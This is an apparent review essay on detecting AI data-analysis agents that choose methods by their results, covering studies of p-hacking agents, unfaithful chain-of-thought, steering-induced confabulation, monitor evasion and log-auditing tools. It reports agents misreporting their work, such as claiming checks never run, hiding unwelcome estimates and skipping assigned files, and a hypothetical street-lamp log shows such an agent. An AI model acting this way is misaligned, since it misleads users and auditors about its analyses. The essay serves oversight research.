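Agents disagree even when nobody hints at an answer. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for a large American stock fund and asked them six questions, including whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found it grew by about 6% a year, while the other 60 counted shares and found it shrank by nearly 5% a year. Both answers are right, because the share price roughly doubled over the period. The estimates were almost identical within each group, and the choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variation.

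The agents agreed much more when the instructions defined the measure. For instance, all 150 were told exactly how to calculate the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and all found that it had narrowed. A large part of the variation between runs therefore comes from vagueness in the question.

Another part comes from the model. Gao and Xiao used 100 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Claude Opus 4.6, and the two had different habits:

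| Choice | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures market efficiency by autocorrelation (how far one return predicts the next) | 87% | 0% |
| Measures trading volume in dollars | 50% | 80% |
| Uses a logarithmic scale for the gap between buying and selling prices | 10% | 86% |
| Uses monthly instead of daily data | 6% | 28% |

All 50 Opus agents measured market efficiency with a variance ratio, which compares price swings over longer and shorter intervals. Gao and Xiao call habits like this "empirical styles" and attribute them to training. That explanation is plausible, but every agent had the same data, so the study can't rule out that some of these habits were reactions to results.

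Each agent then received written reviews from two AI reviewers and revised its report. The reviews led 44% of agents to change their estimates by more than half a percentage point a year, but didn't bring the estimates closer together. Next, every agent read the five highest-rated reports. After that, 78 of the 90 agents that had measured trading volume in dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars.

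These agents could see the results in the reports, so they could have changed methods to get a preferred answer. But if they had all preferred growth or all preferred decline, they would have moved mostly in one direction. Gao and Xiao think the agents imitated whichever report they attended to most, without considering whether its measure was better. A log of such a run would show a change of method for no good statistical reason, but the change would not have depended on the agent's own estimate.

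Spread in the results does let a user select among them. Bertran and colleagues warn that a user can easily run an agent many times and keep the most favourable report. The log of that run might show no sign of selection, because the selection happened outside the run.

### Selection within a run

The most recent evidence on selection itself comes from a November 2026 paper by Gunsilius and colleagues. In one test, they ran agents many times on data from Card and Krueger's study of minimum wages and fast-food employment, and collected the p-values the agents reported.

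These p-values bunched just below 0.05. If agents chose their analyses without regard to significance, a p-value of 0.049 should not be much more common than one of 0.051. Gunsilius and colleagues traced the bunching mostly to agents searching through specifications that differed from the original analysis, including other ways of measuring employment.

The team ran the agents' code and compared the agents' choices with the significance of the resulting estimates. The comparison suggested that the agents considered whether an analysis was sensible as well as how significant its result was. Two AI reviewers, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, judged up to 99.5% of the analyses methodologically sound, compared with 86% that passed AI review in the earlier study by Miao and colleagues.

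Using sound methods doesn't prevent an agent from choosing an analysis by its result. If several sound analyses give p-values between 0.03 and 0.20, an agent can report the one with the lowest p-value without making a technical error, and a reviewer who checks only the reported method will find nothing wrong. Claude also explicitly refused to pick the most compelling finding, but Gunsilius and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish that Claude models resist data-driven selection.

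Yang's experiments on health records are also relevant to selection, because most of the agents searched longer after an answer that contradicted their expectations. But Yang measured how long they searched, not how often the extra searching changed their method.

One could also look for selection in finished papers. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) describes a project in which the economist Scott Cunningham used OpenAI's models to analyze all 651 papers that AI agents had written for the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the Social Catalyst Lab. The agents had estimated the effects of policies from real data without human guidance. Cunningham asked whether they p-hack, but he was mainly interested in the papers' rhetoric.

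Finished papers provide limited evidence of how often agents choose analyses by their answers. An excess of p-values just below 0.05 would suggest that some analyses were selected for their results, but a paper may omit the regressions its author discarded. A smooth distribution wouldn't rule out selection, because an agent that chooses by the sign of an estimate may not produce bunching at 0.05. And since each paper has its own question and data, comparing papers doesn't show what any one agent would have done if its answer had been different.

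### Why the figures disagree

The prompts differ more than their short descriptions suggest. Bertran and colleagues told agents what to believe about the hypothesis, within a long prompt that demanded rigour and full documentation. Allen and Peterson told agents what the user wanted to show, in a two-sentence request. The second kind of hint had more effect, which isn't surprising, because "I want to show" can be read as a description of the task, while a stated belief leaves the task unchanged. Allen and Peterson anticipate this objection and reply that a helpful analyst might present the findings charitably but should not change the conclusions.

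The task matters because a welcome answer is easier to reach in some datasets than in others. On one artificial dataset with no effect, *p-hacking-skills* found 1,268 significant specifications out of 25,920, but all of them differed from the planned analysis in at least three choices, so an agent that changed only one or two would have found nothing significant. The strength of the real effect may also matter. In the study by Bertran and colleagues, the largest shift in conclusions, 66 points, was in the programming data, even though those data came from a randomised experiment, which usually leaves an analyst fewer choices than a survey does. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the datasets differed because the underlying effects differed in strength. When an estimate is already near the threshold, a small change in the analysis can reverse the conclusion.

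It is harder to say whether newer models choose analyses by their answers more or less often than older ones. Allen and Peterson found that newer models were more accurate under a neutral prompt but yielded more under pressure, while the AI reviews reported by Gunsilius and colleagues suggest that analyses have become sounder. Both trends could be real, because an agent that knows more sound methods also has more to choose from.

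Most of the figures on steering and spread come from models released in 2025 or early 2026. Yang tested some later models, and they reacted so differently to surprising answers that a rate measured on one model is a poor predictor of the rate for another.

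## Can an agent's stated reasons be trusted?

An agent that changes its method nearly always writes down why, and a reader looking for an outcome-dependent choice will naturally start with that explanation. The stated reason may be false. For example, "likely confounded" would be a mistake if the brightly lit towns were no denser than the others. The reason may also be true but have played no part in the choice. Researchers who study language models call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, so a post hoc rationalization is unfaithful even if it is entirely correct.

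Anyone with the data can check whether a stated reason is true, but it is harder to check whether the reason is faithful, meaning that it actually led to the choice. Psychologists found the same difficulty with people's explanations decades before anyone asked a language model for one.

### How people explain their choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. 40% preferred the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. When the experimenters asked why, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. In another experiment, participants first memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name, for instance, a detergent. The word pairs doubled the share of related answers such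 as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The participants explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly make someone choose as they did, not by recalling the actual cause. Outsiders who only hear a description of the situation give much the same reasons. On this account, a stated reason is right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one, but the speaker can't tell when that is.

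Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, object that the shoppers may have answered correctly. If they inspected the stockings from left to right and took each new pair that seemed at least as good as the last, they were choosing by quality, and position mattered only because it set the order of inspection. Similarly, an agent that runs a check only after an unwelcome answer can report the check accurately and still leave out what prompted it.

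*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) tested whether people notice when they are defending a choice they never made. The experimenters showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the trials, they used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants caught at most 26% of the swaps. In the other cases they explained a preference they hadn't expressed, sometimes citing a detail, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. These explanations were about as specific, emotional and confident as the ones for genuine choices.

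This effect, known as choice blindness, shows that people can fluently explain a choice they didn't make. It doesn't show how often they do this when nobody is tricking them, and choosing between two strangers' faces matters less to most people than choosing a method for their own study.

The closest human parallel to an outcome-dependent method choice comes from hiring. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked participants to evaluate an applicant for police chief and rate how important each kind of credential was for the job. The applicant was a man or a woman, and was either streetwise with little formal education or well educated but not streetwise. Participants who read about an educated man rated education as more important than those who read about an educated woman. They saw the same strengths in the man and the woman but changed the standard to suit whatever the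 man had.

Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) found a similar pattern in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, where men chose a manager for a construction company. One leading candidate had more education and the other had more experience. About three quarters of participants picked the better-educated candidate when that candidate was a man, and 43% did when that candidate was a woman. Half called education the most important criterion in the first case, and 22% did in the second.

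In both studies, any one participant's criterion sounds reasonable, as "likely confounded" does. Only comparing participants who saw different candidates reveals that the criteria depended on the candidate. In another of Uhlmann and Cohen's experiments, the discrimination disappeared when participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender.

Gender bias is only one possible explanation of such results. *Creative destruction in science*, by Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, describes a replication, which Uhlmann also worked on, with preregistered predictions. The replication tested motivated discrimination against three rival theories: that evaluators see what they expect to see, that liberal participants favour the other side, and that participants know how such studies work. The size and even the direction of the bias could well differ between samples, so the 2005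 figures are a poor guide to how often people shift their criteria. The design applies to agents regardless of which group the participants favour.

### Influences that models don't mention

Language models learn from text full of plausible reasons. Much of the research on whether their own reasons are faithful has focused on the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer.

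In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues planted influences in the prompts they gave to models. In one version, the prompt began with worked examples whose correct option was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then leaned towards (A) on new questions. Such influences lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the influence.

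In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, published the same year, Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or replaced it with filler, and checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same without the reasoning, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. Cutting the reasoning short changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three of eight tasks, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems.

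Both studies interfered with the model, so they don't show how often it rationalizes without interference. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models without interfering, by asking them whether X is bigger than Y and then whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. At least one of the two arguments had to be wrong, and the consistent bias towards yes or no suggests that the answer came before the argument. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but in only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The last two are reasoning models, which developers train to write long deliberations before they answer.

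Reasoning models' stated reasons look much less trustworthy when there is something specific to disclose. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. In cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

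The two sets of results are compatible because a model can omit an influence without contradicting itself. Arcuschin and colleagues count contradictions, which are rare in a capable model, while Chen and colleagues count omissions. An agent that follows the sign rule on the street lamps makes only an omission.

These percentages can't serve as estimates for method choices. A model may leave out a professor's remark because citing someone else's opinion would make a weak argument, but it has good reason to discuss a regression result, which is evidence it produced itself. Agents sometimes do so openly, as in the immigration study, where one chose a survey question because it had the clearest negative estimate.

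### Finding the answer before the reasoning

In all the experiments so far, researchers used a model's behaviour to infer what influenced it. With an open model, they can also examine its activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes each token (a word or part of a word). The model uses these numbers to choose the next token. A probe is a simple formula meant to extract some piece of information from them.

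Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built probes for the model's final answer. They used five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families and four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The probe takes the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the model starts its reasoning. Cox and colleagues averaged them over 500 training questions, separately for those the model went on to answer yes (μ_yes) and no (μ_no), and subtracted:

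w = μ_yes − μ_no.

The vector w is a direction in the space of activations. The probe scores a new question by the cosine similarity between w and the activations for that question, which is high when they point the same way. Cox and colleagues measured the probe's success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" run scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" run. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

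| Task | AUC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 |
| Judging whether social behaviour is acceptable | 0.993–0.998 |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 |

On the first two tasks, the probe could tell almost perfectly what the model would answer before it had written a word of reasoning.

A high AUC doesn't prove that the model has already decided. If a question is easy, anyone can predict what a careful reasoner will conclude, and the activations might merely contain the facts that lead there. Cox and colleagues therefore tested whether the signal also influences the answer. While the model was writing, they added a multiple of w to its activations at every token:

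x_t → x_t + αw,

where x_t stands for the activations at token t and α sets the strength. This technique is called steering. A positive α pushes the model towards yes and a negative one towards no. For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. Steering along w changed more answers than the random pushes did, most clearly in the two largest models. The random pushes had some effect as well, since a badly disturbed model ends up guessing and changes about half its answers.

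One model correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw to be implausible, but when steered toward the opposite answer, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, meaning that the model invents a false premise to support the imposed answer. In other cases, the premises were still true but the conclusion no longer followed from them.

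Confabulation wasn't the usual result, though. Cox and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to classify the reasoning behind a random sample of 200 flipped answers. It labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as having true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. Many of those 108 were plainly incoherent. It wrongly labelled the other five as sound. Repeating the classification gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

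Cox and colleagues point out a limitation of their steering experiment. They steered the activations while the model was writing its final answer as well as its reasoning, so part of the effect may come from directly shifting the final choice between yes and no. The confabulated premises are better evidence, because steering the final answer alone would not have made the model claim that Messi plays basketball. They show that a model's leaning towards an answer can produce its reasons.

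A model's early leaning towards an answer isn't always final. Cox and colleagues found that models mostly didn't need their own reasoning to reach an answer, but that bad reasoning could still change it. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with reasoning that contained a deliberate mistake changed between 52% and 78% of answers on the anachronism questions.

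A strong leaning may also affect the content and length of the written reasoning. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) measured a model's initial belief by the probabilities it gave each option when answering directly. When that belief was stronger, the reasoning was shorter, dwelt more on the favoured answer and argued less against the alternatives. A short, one-sided justification is still a weak warning sign, because easy questions also deserve short answers and most of this evidence comes from one seven-billion-parameter model answering commonsense questions.

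### Judging a single explanation

Most of the results above are rates over many questions, but an auditor usually has a single log to judge. In *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well detectors do on individual cases. They collected over 1,000 pieces of reasoning from four models on logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. Two specialists labelled each piece as faithful or unfaithful, discussed their disagreements, and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve.

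The detectors fell into three main groups. Some altered the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed, as Lanham and colleagues had done. Others tracked the probabilities the model assigned to its words. The third group consisted of language models that judged the reasoning against written criteria. Shen and colleagues scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of its flags that are right with the share of unfaithful cases it catches. A detector scores 50 out of 100 if half its flags are wrong and it misses half the unfaithful cases.

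The table shows the range of F1 scores across the four subjects for random guessing, for one of the better alteration tests, and for the judge that assessed the reasoning as a whole.

| Model that wrote the reasoning | Random guessing | Inserting mistakes | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 35–44 | 48–67 | 68–79 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35–47 | 38–59 | 65–76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10–38 | 15–46 | 51–71 |
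| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14–35 | 38–44 | 42–55 |

The judge did best in most cases, but its scores were much lower for the stronger models. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more plausible rationalizations. Part of the drop occurs because unfaithful cases are rarer, which lowers F1 even for random guessing. But agreement corrected for chance also fell, from 46 for LLaMA to 30 for Gemini on the logic questions.

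The labels are a bigger problem because nobody can observe the process that produced an answer. The specialists relied on visible signs, most often skipped steps and one-sided explanation. In one example, a model had to name an ethnic group that loves dancing. It chose the Irish and dismissed the option that no group universally loves dancing, on the grounds that this contradicted the question. The annotators wrote "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning", which is a fair but unconfirmed suspicion.

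The judges received a similar description of unfaithfulness, so their high scores partly measure whether a program reads text the way two specialists do. The alteration tests measure whether the answer depends on the written steps. Their low scores may mean that the tests don't work or that the labels are wrong. Neither the judges nor the specialists would have any reason to flag the street lamp log, where the justification is correct, follows from the data and skips nothing.

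The benchmark gives good evidence against trusting the reasoning whenever the answer is right. The specialists labeled the reasoning unfaithful for 185 of the 790 correct answers (23%) and 204 of the 393 wrong ones (about half).

### From short questions to agents

A model answering a multiple-choice question starts reasoning before it has seen the answer, but an agent that justifies a method after running it has already seen the estimate. In the street lamp log, the slope of −1.2 was already in the model's context when it wrote "likely confounded".

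Developers sometimes produce training data by giving a model a question and its answer and asking for the steps in between. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the answer influences those steps. At each word, Peng and colleagues compared how uncertain the model was about what to write next when it could see the answer and when it couldn't, then averaged the difference. A larger reduction in uncertainty means the answer is guiding the text more.

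Peng and colleagues then tried to fix this by instructing the model to "Reason step by step, but do not reveal the answer until the end." The reasoning now shared fewer words with the answer, but the answer influenced its wording more than before. They compare this to people who are told not to think of something and have to keep it in mind to avoid it. If agents behave the same way, telling them to justify their methods without referring to results would produce justifications that seem independent of the results but aren't, and searching those justifications for mentions of the estimate would find little. The experiments used general chat questions and a four-billion-parameter model, so this is still a conjecture for data analysis.

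Unlike question-answering models, agents also leave a record of what they did, which an auditor can compare with their accounts. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) made this comparison using public logs of agents fixing software bugs, with roughly 280 to 300 runs for each agent. Recall is the share of an agent's actions, such as reading a file or running a test, that its account mentions. Precision measures how far the actions in the account match those in the log. Oderinwale also calculated precision for shuffled accounts as a baseline.

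| Model | Recall | Precision | Precision of shuffled accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.7 with extended thinking | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Claude 4 with extended thinking | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The recall figures are fairly reassuring, since these agents left out at most a quarter of what they did. The precision figures are less reassuring, because an agent's own account scored at most about 0.15 higher than a shuffled one, and no higher for the two Claude models with extended thinking. Shuffled accounts score high because nearly every bug fix involves reading, editing and testing.

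Those two models also wrote the longest accounts relative to what they did. A model that deliberates at length mentions options it later drops, which would lower its precision even if it misreported nothing. Even so, the accounts did not help predict whether a run had succeeded. Oderinwale predicted each run's outcome from the most similar other run, and did no better than chance when comparing the agents' descriptions. Comparing their recorded actions gave better predictions.

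These models are at least two generations old. The comparison also covers only which actions an agent mentions, not why it took them, so an agent could score perfectly on both measures and still give a false motive for every step. The modest lesson for data analysis is that an agent's commands are a more reliable record of which regressions it ran than its summary.

### When the reasoning is informative

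However, some tests of faithfulness penalise sensible behaviour. If a researcher slips a mistake into a model's reasoning on an easy question it knows the answer to, the model can either follow the mistake or ignore it and answer correctly. Cox and colleagues note that ignoring the mistake is arguably what we want, yet these tests count it as unfaithful.

Models can work out only so much without writing it down. On the logic questions, where reasoning improved accuracy most, the probes were weakest, which suggests that the models were working out the answer as they wrote. Within that task, however, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (from 65.4% correct to 89.6%), yet its early answer was also the easiest for probes to read (AUC 0.878). Cox and colleagues also tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. Its probes were considerably weaker except on anachronisms, and steering it changed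 hardly any more answers than random pushes did. They suspect that reasoning models depend more on what they write, because training rewards text that helps them reach correct answers.

*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning text that rationalizes an answer from text the model uses to work the answer out. If a misdeed is too complicated for a model to carry out without written steps, the model has to write down steps that reveal it. Models in the paper's experiments could learn to hide such steps, but only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

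The necessity argument is stronger when choosing a method by its answer is difficult, so it covers extensive searches much better than a single well-timed switch. An agent can't search 24 specifications of the street lamp regression in its head. It has to run them, and the log will show the commands even if the agent never mentions them. But a model can switch methods because a slope has the wrong sign without writing out any steps, since a minus sign is easy to notice and the usual remedies for confounding are familiar. The single switch is also the case where the log contains the least other evidence.

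### What a justification can support as evidence

A statement should change an auditor's mind only to the extent that the agent is more likely to write it under one decision rule than under the other. The phrase "likely confounded" is almost useless as evidence, since an agent could easily write it about the street lamps under either rule. An admission such as "it has the clearest negative estimate" is strong evidence that the agent used the estimates, because an agent that ignored them would have little reason to write it.

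An agent's admission that a choice depended on the answer is much stronger evidence than the absence of an admission. As a hypothetical example, suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a choice did or did not depend on the answer. Suppose too that agents admit dependence in 25% of the cases where it exists, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints, and wrongly admit it in 1% of the cases where it doesn't. An admission then raises the probability of dependence from 50% to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01), or 96%, while the absence of one lowers it only to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.99), or 43%. An explicit denial such as "not a result-driven decision" may be little more informative than silence, since an agent that doesn't register the influence will deny it in good faith.

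A false reason also doesn't prove that the agent chose its method for the result. An agent that cites a density problem absent from the data may have rationalized, or it may have made a mistake. Checking the reason against the code and data is useful because it shows whether the reason is true and whether the agent had run the relevant diagnostic before giving it, but this can't establish whether the agent would have kept the same method if the result had been the opposite. Testing that requires comparing runs, just as exposing the shifting criteria for police chiefs required comparing participants.

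An agent can give an unfaithful reason without meaning to mislead anyone. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish misleading output that is a side effect of training from output that a system selects to create a false belief. They place unfaithful reasoning mostly in the first group, on the grounds that training rewards plausible-sounding explanations over accurate introspection. Calling it strategic would require evidence that the system had an objective, represented the deception as serving that objective and chose its words for that purpose. Either process can produce the same sentence, so the wording of a justification can't show which one produced it.

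A justification is more credible when it defends the method rather than the agent's motive for choosing it. If lamps do correlate with population density, a reader can accept the criticism of the simple regression without trusting the agent, but that doesn't make the replacement's p-value valid.

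## What signs can be read in a log?

A stated justification is weak evidence on its own, but a log also contains the agent's commands and their results, in order. An auditor can compare each justification with what the agent had done and seen by then. This comparison can't always identify the decision rule, since the diagnostic rule and the sign rule left identical logs in the street lamp example. Most real logs are longer, though, and offer more to check.

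### A procedure for one log

A decision point is a place where the agent settled on one option when it could reasonably have taken another. The auditor works through the log in six steps:

1. List every decision point. This includes exclusions, the treatment of missing values, the calculation of standard errors, the verdict rule and the decision to stop, as well as the choice of regression.
2. For each decision, write down which estimates, p-values and charts the agent had seen by then.
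3. Find the stated reason and note when the agent first wrote it.
4. Check whether the agent ran the diagnostic it cites, whether it did so before the choice, and what the result was.
5. Check whether the agent applied the same standard to welcome answers.
6. List what the agent ran but didn't report, and what it planned but didn't run.

In the second step, an estimate counts as seen once the software has printed it, even if the agent doesn't comment on it. The timing in the third step matters because if a reason first appears in the final report, the agent may have thought of it after seeing all the results. A written plan may also date from after the results, so the auditor should confirm that the agent saved it before the first regression and didn't edit it later.

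For the fifth step, the auditor needs to know which answer the user or agent wanted. The user may have stated a preference, or the agent may have called a result "unexpected". Without such clues, the auditor can still count how many checks followed each result.

The procedure depends on a complete record of the commands. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that separate software intercept each command on its way to the tool, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's account. In one case, an agent reported a search in the Montreal region when its command had named Ashburn. The software compares the intercepted commands with the agent's account and scores how well they match, counting both invented commands and hidden ones. It can't verify the agent's reasoning, which is still self-reported.

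### A worked example

Suppose another agent analyses the street lamp data, and the user has again said that lighting ought to help. The agent clusters its standard errors by town, which accounts for how a town's scores tend to be similar across years.

| Entry | Command and result | What the agent writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prints the column names and ten rows | "I'll regress safety on lamps." |
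| 2 | Simple regression: −1.2, p = 0.01 | "Unexpected sign." |
| 3 | Town fixed effects, clustered standard errors: +0.9, p = 0.09 | "The density check shows that dense towns have more lamps, so the simple regression is confounded." |
| 4 | Plots each town's scores over time | "Town 17 looks like an outlier." |
| 5 | Same model without Town 17: +1.1, p = 0.04 | "This is more reliable." |
| 6 | Writes the report | "With town fixed effects, each extra lamp goes with a score 1.1 points higher (p = 0.04). We excluded one town with anomalous scores." |

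The first five steps of the procedure give the auditor this worksheet:

| Decision | Latest result seen | Stated reason | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add fixed effects | −1.2, p = 0.01 | A density check | The agent never ran one |
| Cluster the standard errors | −1.2, p = 0.01 | None | No reason to check |
| Drop Town 17 | +0.9, p = 0.09 | It is an outlier | One plot and no criterion |
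| Stop | +1.1, p = 0.04 | "More reliable" | No check of the new model |

The sixth step adds that the report omits both the −1.2 and the +0.9.

The auditor can now run the missing density check. Lamps are correlated with density in these data, so fixed effects are a defensible choice, even though the agent falsely claimed to have checked. The agent may have guessed the correlation from the column names.

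Dropping Town 17 looks worse, because the agent searched for outliers when p was 0.09 and stopped when it was 0.04. The auditor can apply a single outlier criterion to all 40 towns. If five others are as extreme as Town 17, the agent was selective. If Town 17 is the only one that extreme, the exclusion is easier to defend, though the agent might not have looked for outliers if the first p-value had been 0.03.

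The unexplained clustering counts slightly in the agent's favour. It is standard for data like these and usually makes p-values larger, so an agent that cared only about significance would have had little reason to add it.

### Ranking the signs

How much a sign should count depends on how much more often agents leave it when their choice depends on the answer than when it doesn't. None of the studies in this area has measured those frequencies sign by sign, so the following order, from strongest to weakest, is a matter of judgement:

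1. The agent writes that it prefers a method for its result, as in "it has the clearest negative estimate".
2. After seeing the estimates, the agent departs from its own plan or verdict rule, and the departure produces the welcome answer.
3. The agent cites a diagnostic that it never ran, or one whose result pointed the other way.
4. The agent runs a check only after unwelcome answers.
5. The report omits analyses that gave less welcome answers.
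6. The code contains a decision that the agent doesn't explain anywhere.
7. The agent changes its method after seeing an estimate.

All of these signs have innocent explanations, even the first, because an agent may prefer a "clear" estimate for its precision. The last is very weak evidence by itself, because agents tend to fit a model early and so make nearly every later choice after seeing some estimate. The opposite order is much more informative, because if the agent fixed its method before it had seen anything about the outcome, the choice can't have depended on the answer, unless the agent already knew the result from a well-known dataset.

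A diagnostic that the agent cites but never ran would rank higher as a sign if agents were otherwise careful about such claims. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, or about 54% of all runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. The task gave them no particular answer to prefer, so a false claim to have checked something is often just careless reporting. It is stronger evidence of an outcome-dependent choice if the agent's claims are accurate elsewhere in the log and false only where a result was unwelcome.

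The same paper cites a second experiment that is relevant to the fourth sign. When researchers made tools return faulty results, agents reported the problem in 91% of trials if the tool gave an explicit error, but in only 59% if it gave a plausible wrong value. Agents thus check results that look wrong more readily than results that look right, and they can do this without favouring either answer. Choices made this way are still outcome-dependent, because the agent would not have checked a wrong answer that looked plausible.

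Several signs in one log don't add up as independent evidence, since a careless agent may leave many of them at once.

### Finding the decisions an agent doesn't mention

Listing decision points by hand is slow, and a reader who starts from the report will miss whatever it omits. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a system that extracts decisions from a whole collection of analyses. Language models read the finished script and written report for each analysis.

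The system first labels every line of code as a decision or some kind of non-decision, such as loading a file or drawing a chart. If the model leaves out a line, the software rejects its answer and prompts it again. The system then divides the report into separate claims and links each decision in the code to the claims that describe it. A decision with no matching claim is a "silent decision". In the street lamp log, the use of clustered standard errors is a silent decision because the report doesn't mention it. If a claim describes a step differently from how the code performs it, the system records a misalignment.

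Next, the system groups decisions across analyses. Different wordings of the same action become one option, and competing options form a fork. The model classifies two options as competing if a competent analyst could not do both in one script. For example, treating skin tone as a continuous scale and splitting it into two groups are alternatives in the same fork. Excluding outliers and clustering standard errors belong to different forks because an analyst can do both.

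Balaji and colleagues tried the system on the red-card question from the study by Bertran and colleagues. They used 204 of that study's AI analyses, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 19 analyses by human teams. The system found 3,946 decisions, about 18 per analysis, and grouped them into 777 options and 317 forks.

Most forks came up in only a few analyses. Balaji and colleagues call a fork pivotal if at least 25% of the analyses reach it and its effective number of options exceeds 1.5. For options with shares s₁, s₂ and so on, the effective number is

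1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …).

An even split between two options gives 2, while a 90–10 split gives 1.22. Skipping the fork also counts as an option. Seventeen forks qualified.

An auditor with limited time could start with the method choices most closely associated with the verdict. In these analyses, how standard errors were calculated had the strongest association. Choices about missing skin-tone ratings and the middle skin-tone category were also associated with it. These associations may not be causal, because nobody assigned the choices at random and they tend to occur together.

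Between 7% and 9% of decisions were silent, or one or two per analysis. From the prose alone, the system recovered about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53% of those in the human ones. These rates are lower than the share of silent decisions would suggest, probably because it's easier to match a vague sentence to a known line of code than to work out the decision from the sentence. When a report mentioned a decision, its description agreed with the code 92% of the time for AI analyses and 85% for human ones.

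The silent-decision rate depends heavily on which model does the reading. In one comparison, replacing Claude Opus with Claude Sonnet roughly doubled the rate, and Balaji and colleagues haven't established which figure is more accurate. A single silent decision therefore needs to be checked in the code before it is treated as a sign of anything.

Common forks are more stable than rare ones. When Balaji and colleagues repeated the whole extraction, all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached in one version reappeared in the other. The rare forks varied, and the total ranged from about 281 to 317 on identical input. Human raters also noticed that some forks mixed the choice of which variables enter the model with the choice of how to transform them. The full run cost $804, including about $1.91 per analysis to extract the decisions.

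ForkSCOPE helps mainly with the first and third steps of the procedure, listing decisions and finding the stated reasons. It reads only what the agent delivered, so it can miss the order of events. If the street lamp agent's final script contains only the last regression, that script won't show the −1.2 estimate or that the agent saw it before adding fixed effects.

The system's viewer shows how much each fork contributes to the variation in results, but not the direction in which each option moves them. This is worth copying in any audit because reviewers then have to judge the options on their merits. An auditor who knows that a choice produced the welcome answer may judge it more harshly for that reason, which would make the audit outcome-dependent as well.

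### Searching records with fixed scripts

An ordinary program can search for signs defined in advance, and it always gives the same output for the same files. *gwBenchmarks* (Islam, Wadekar and Zhou, 2026) used such programs to search the work of 15 agent configurations on eight tasks from gravitational-wave astronomy, such as approximating the signal from two merging black holes.

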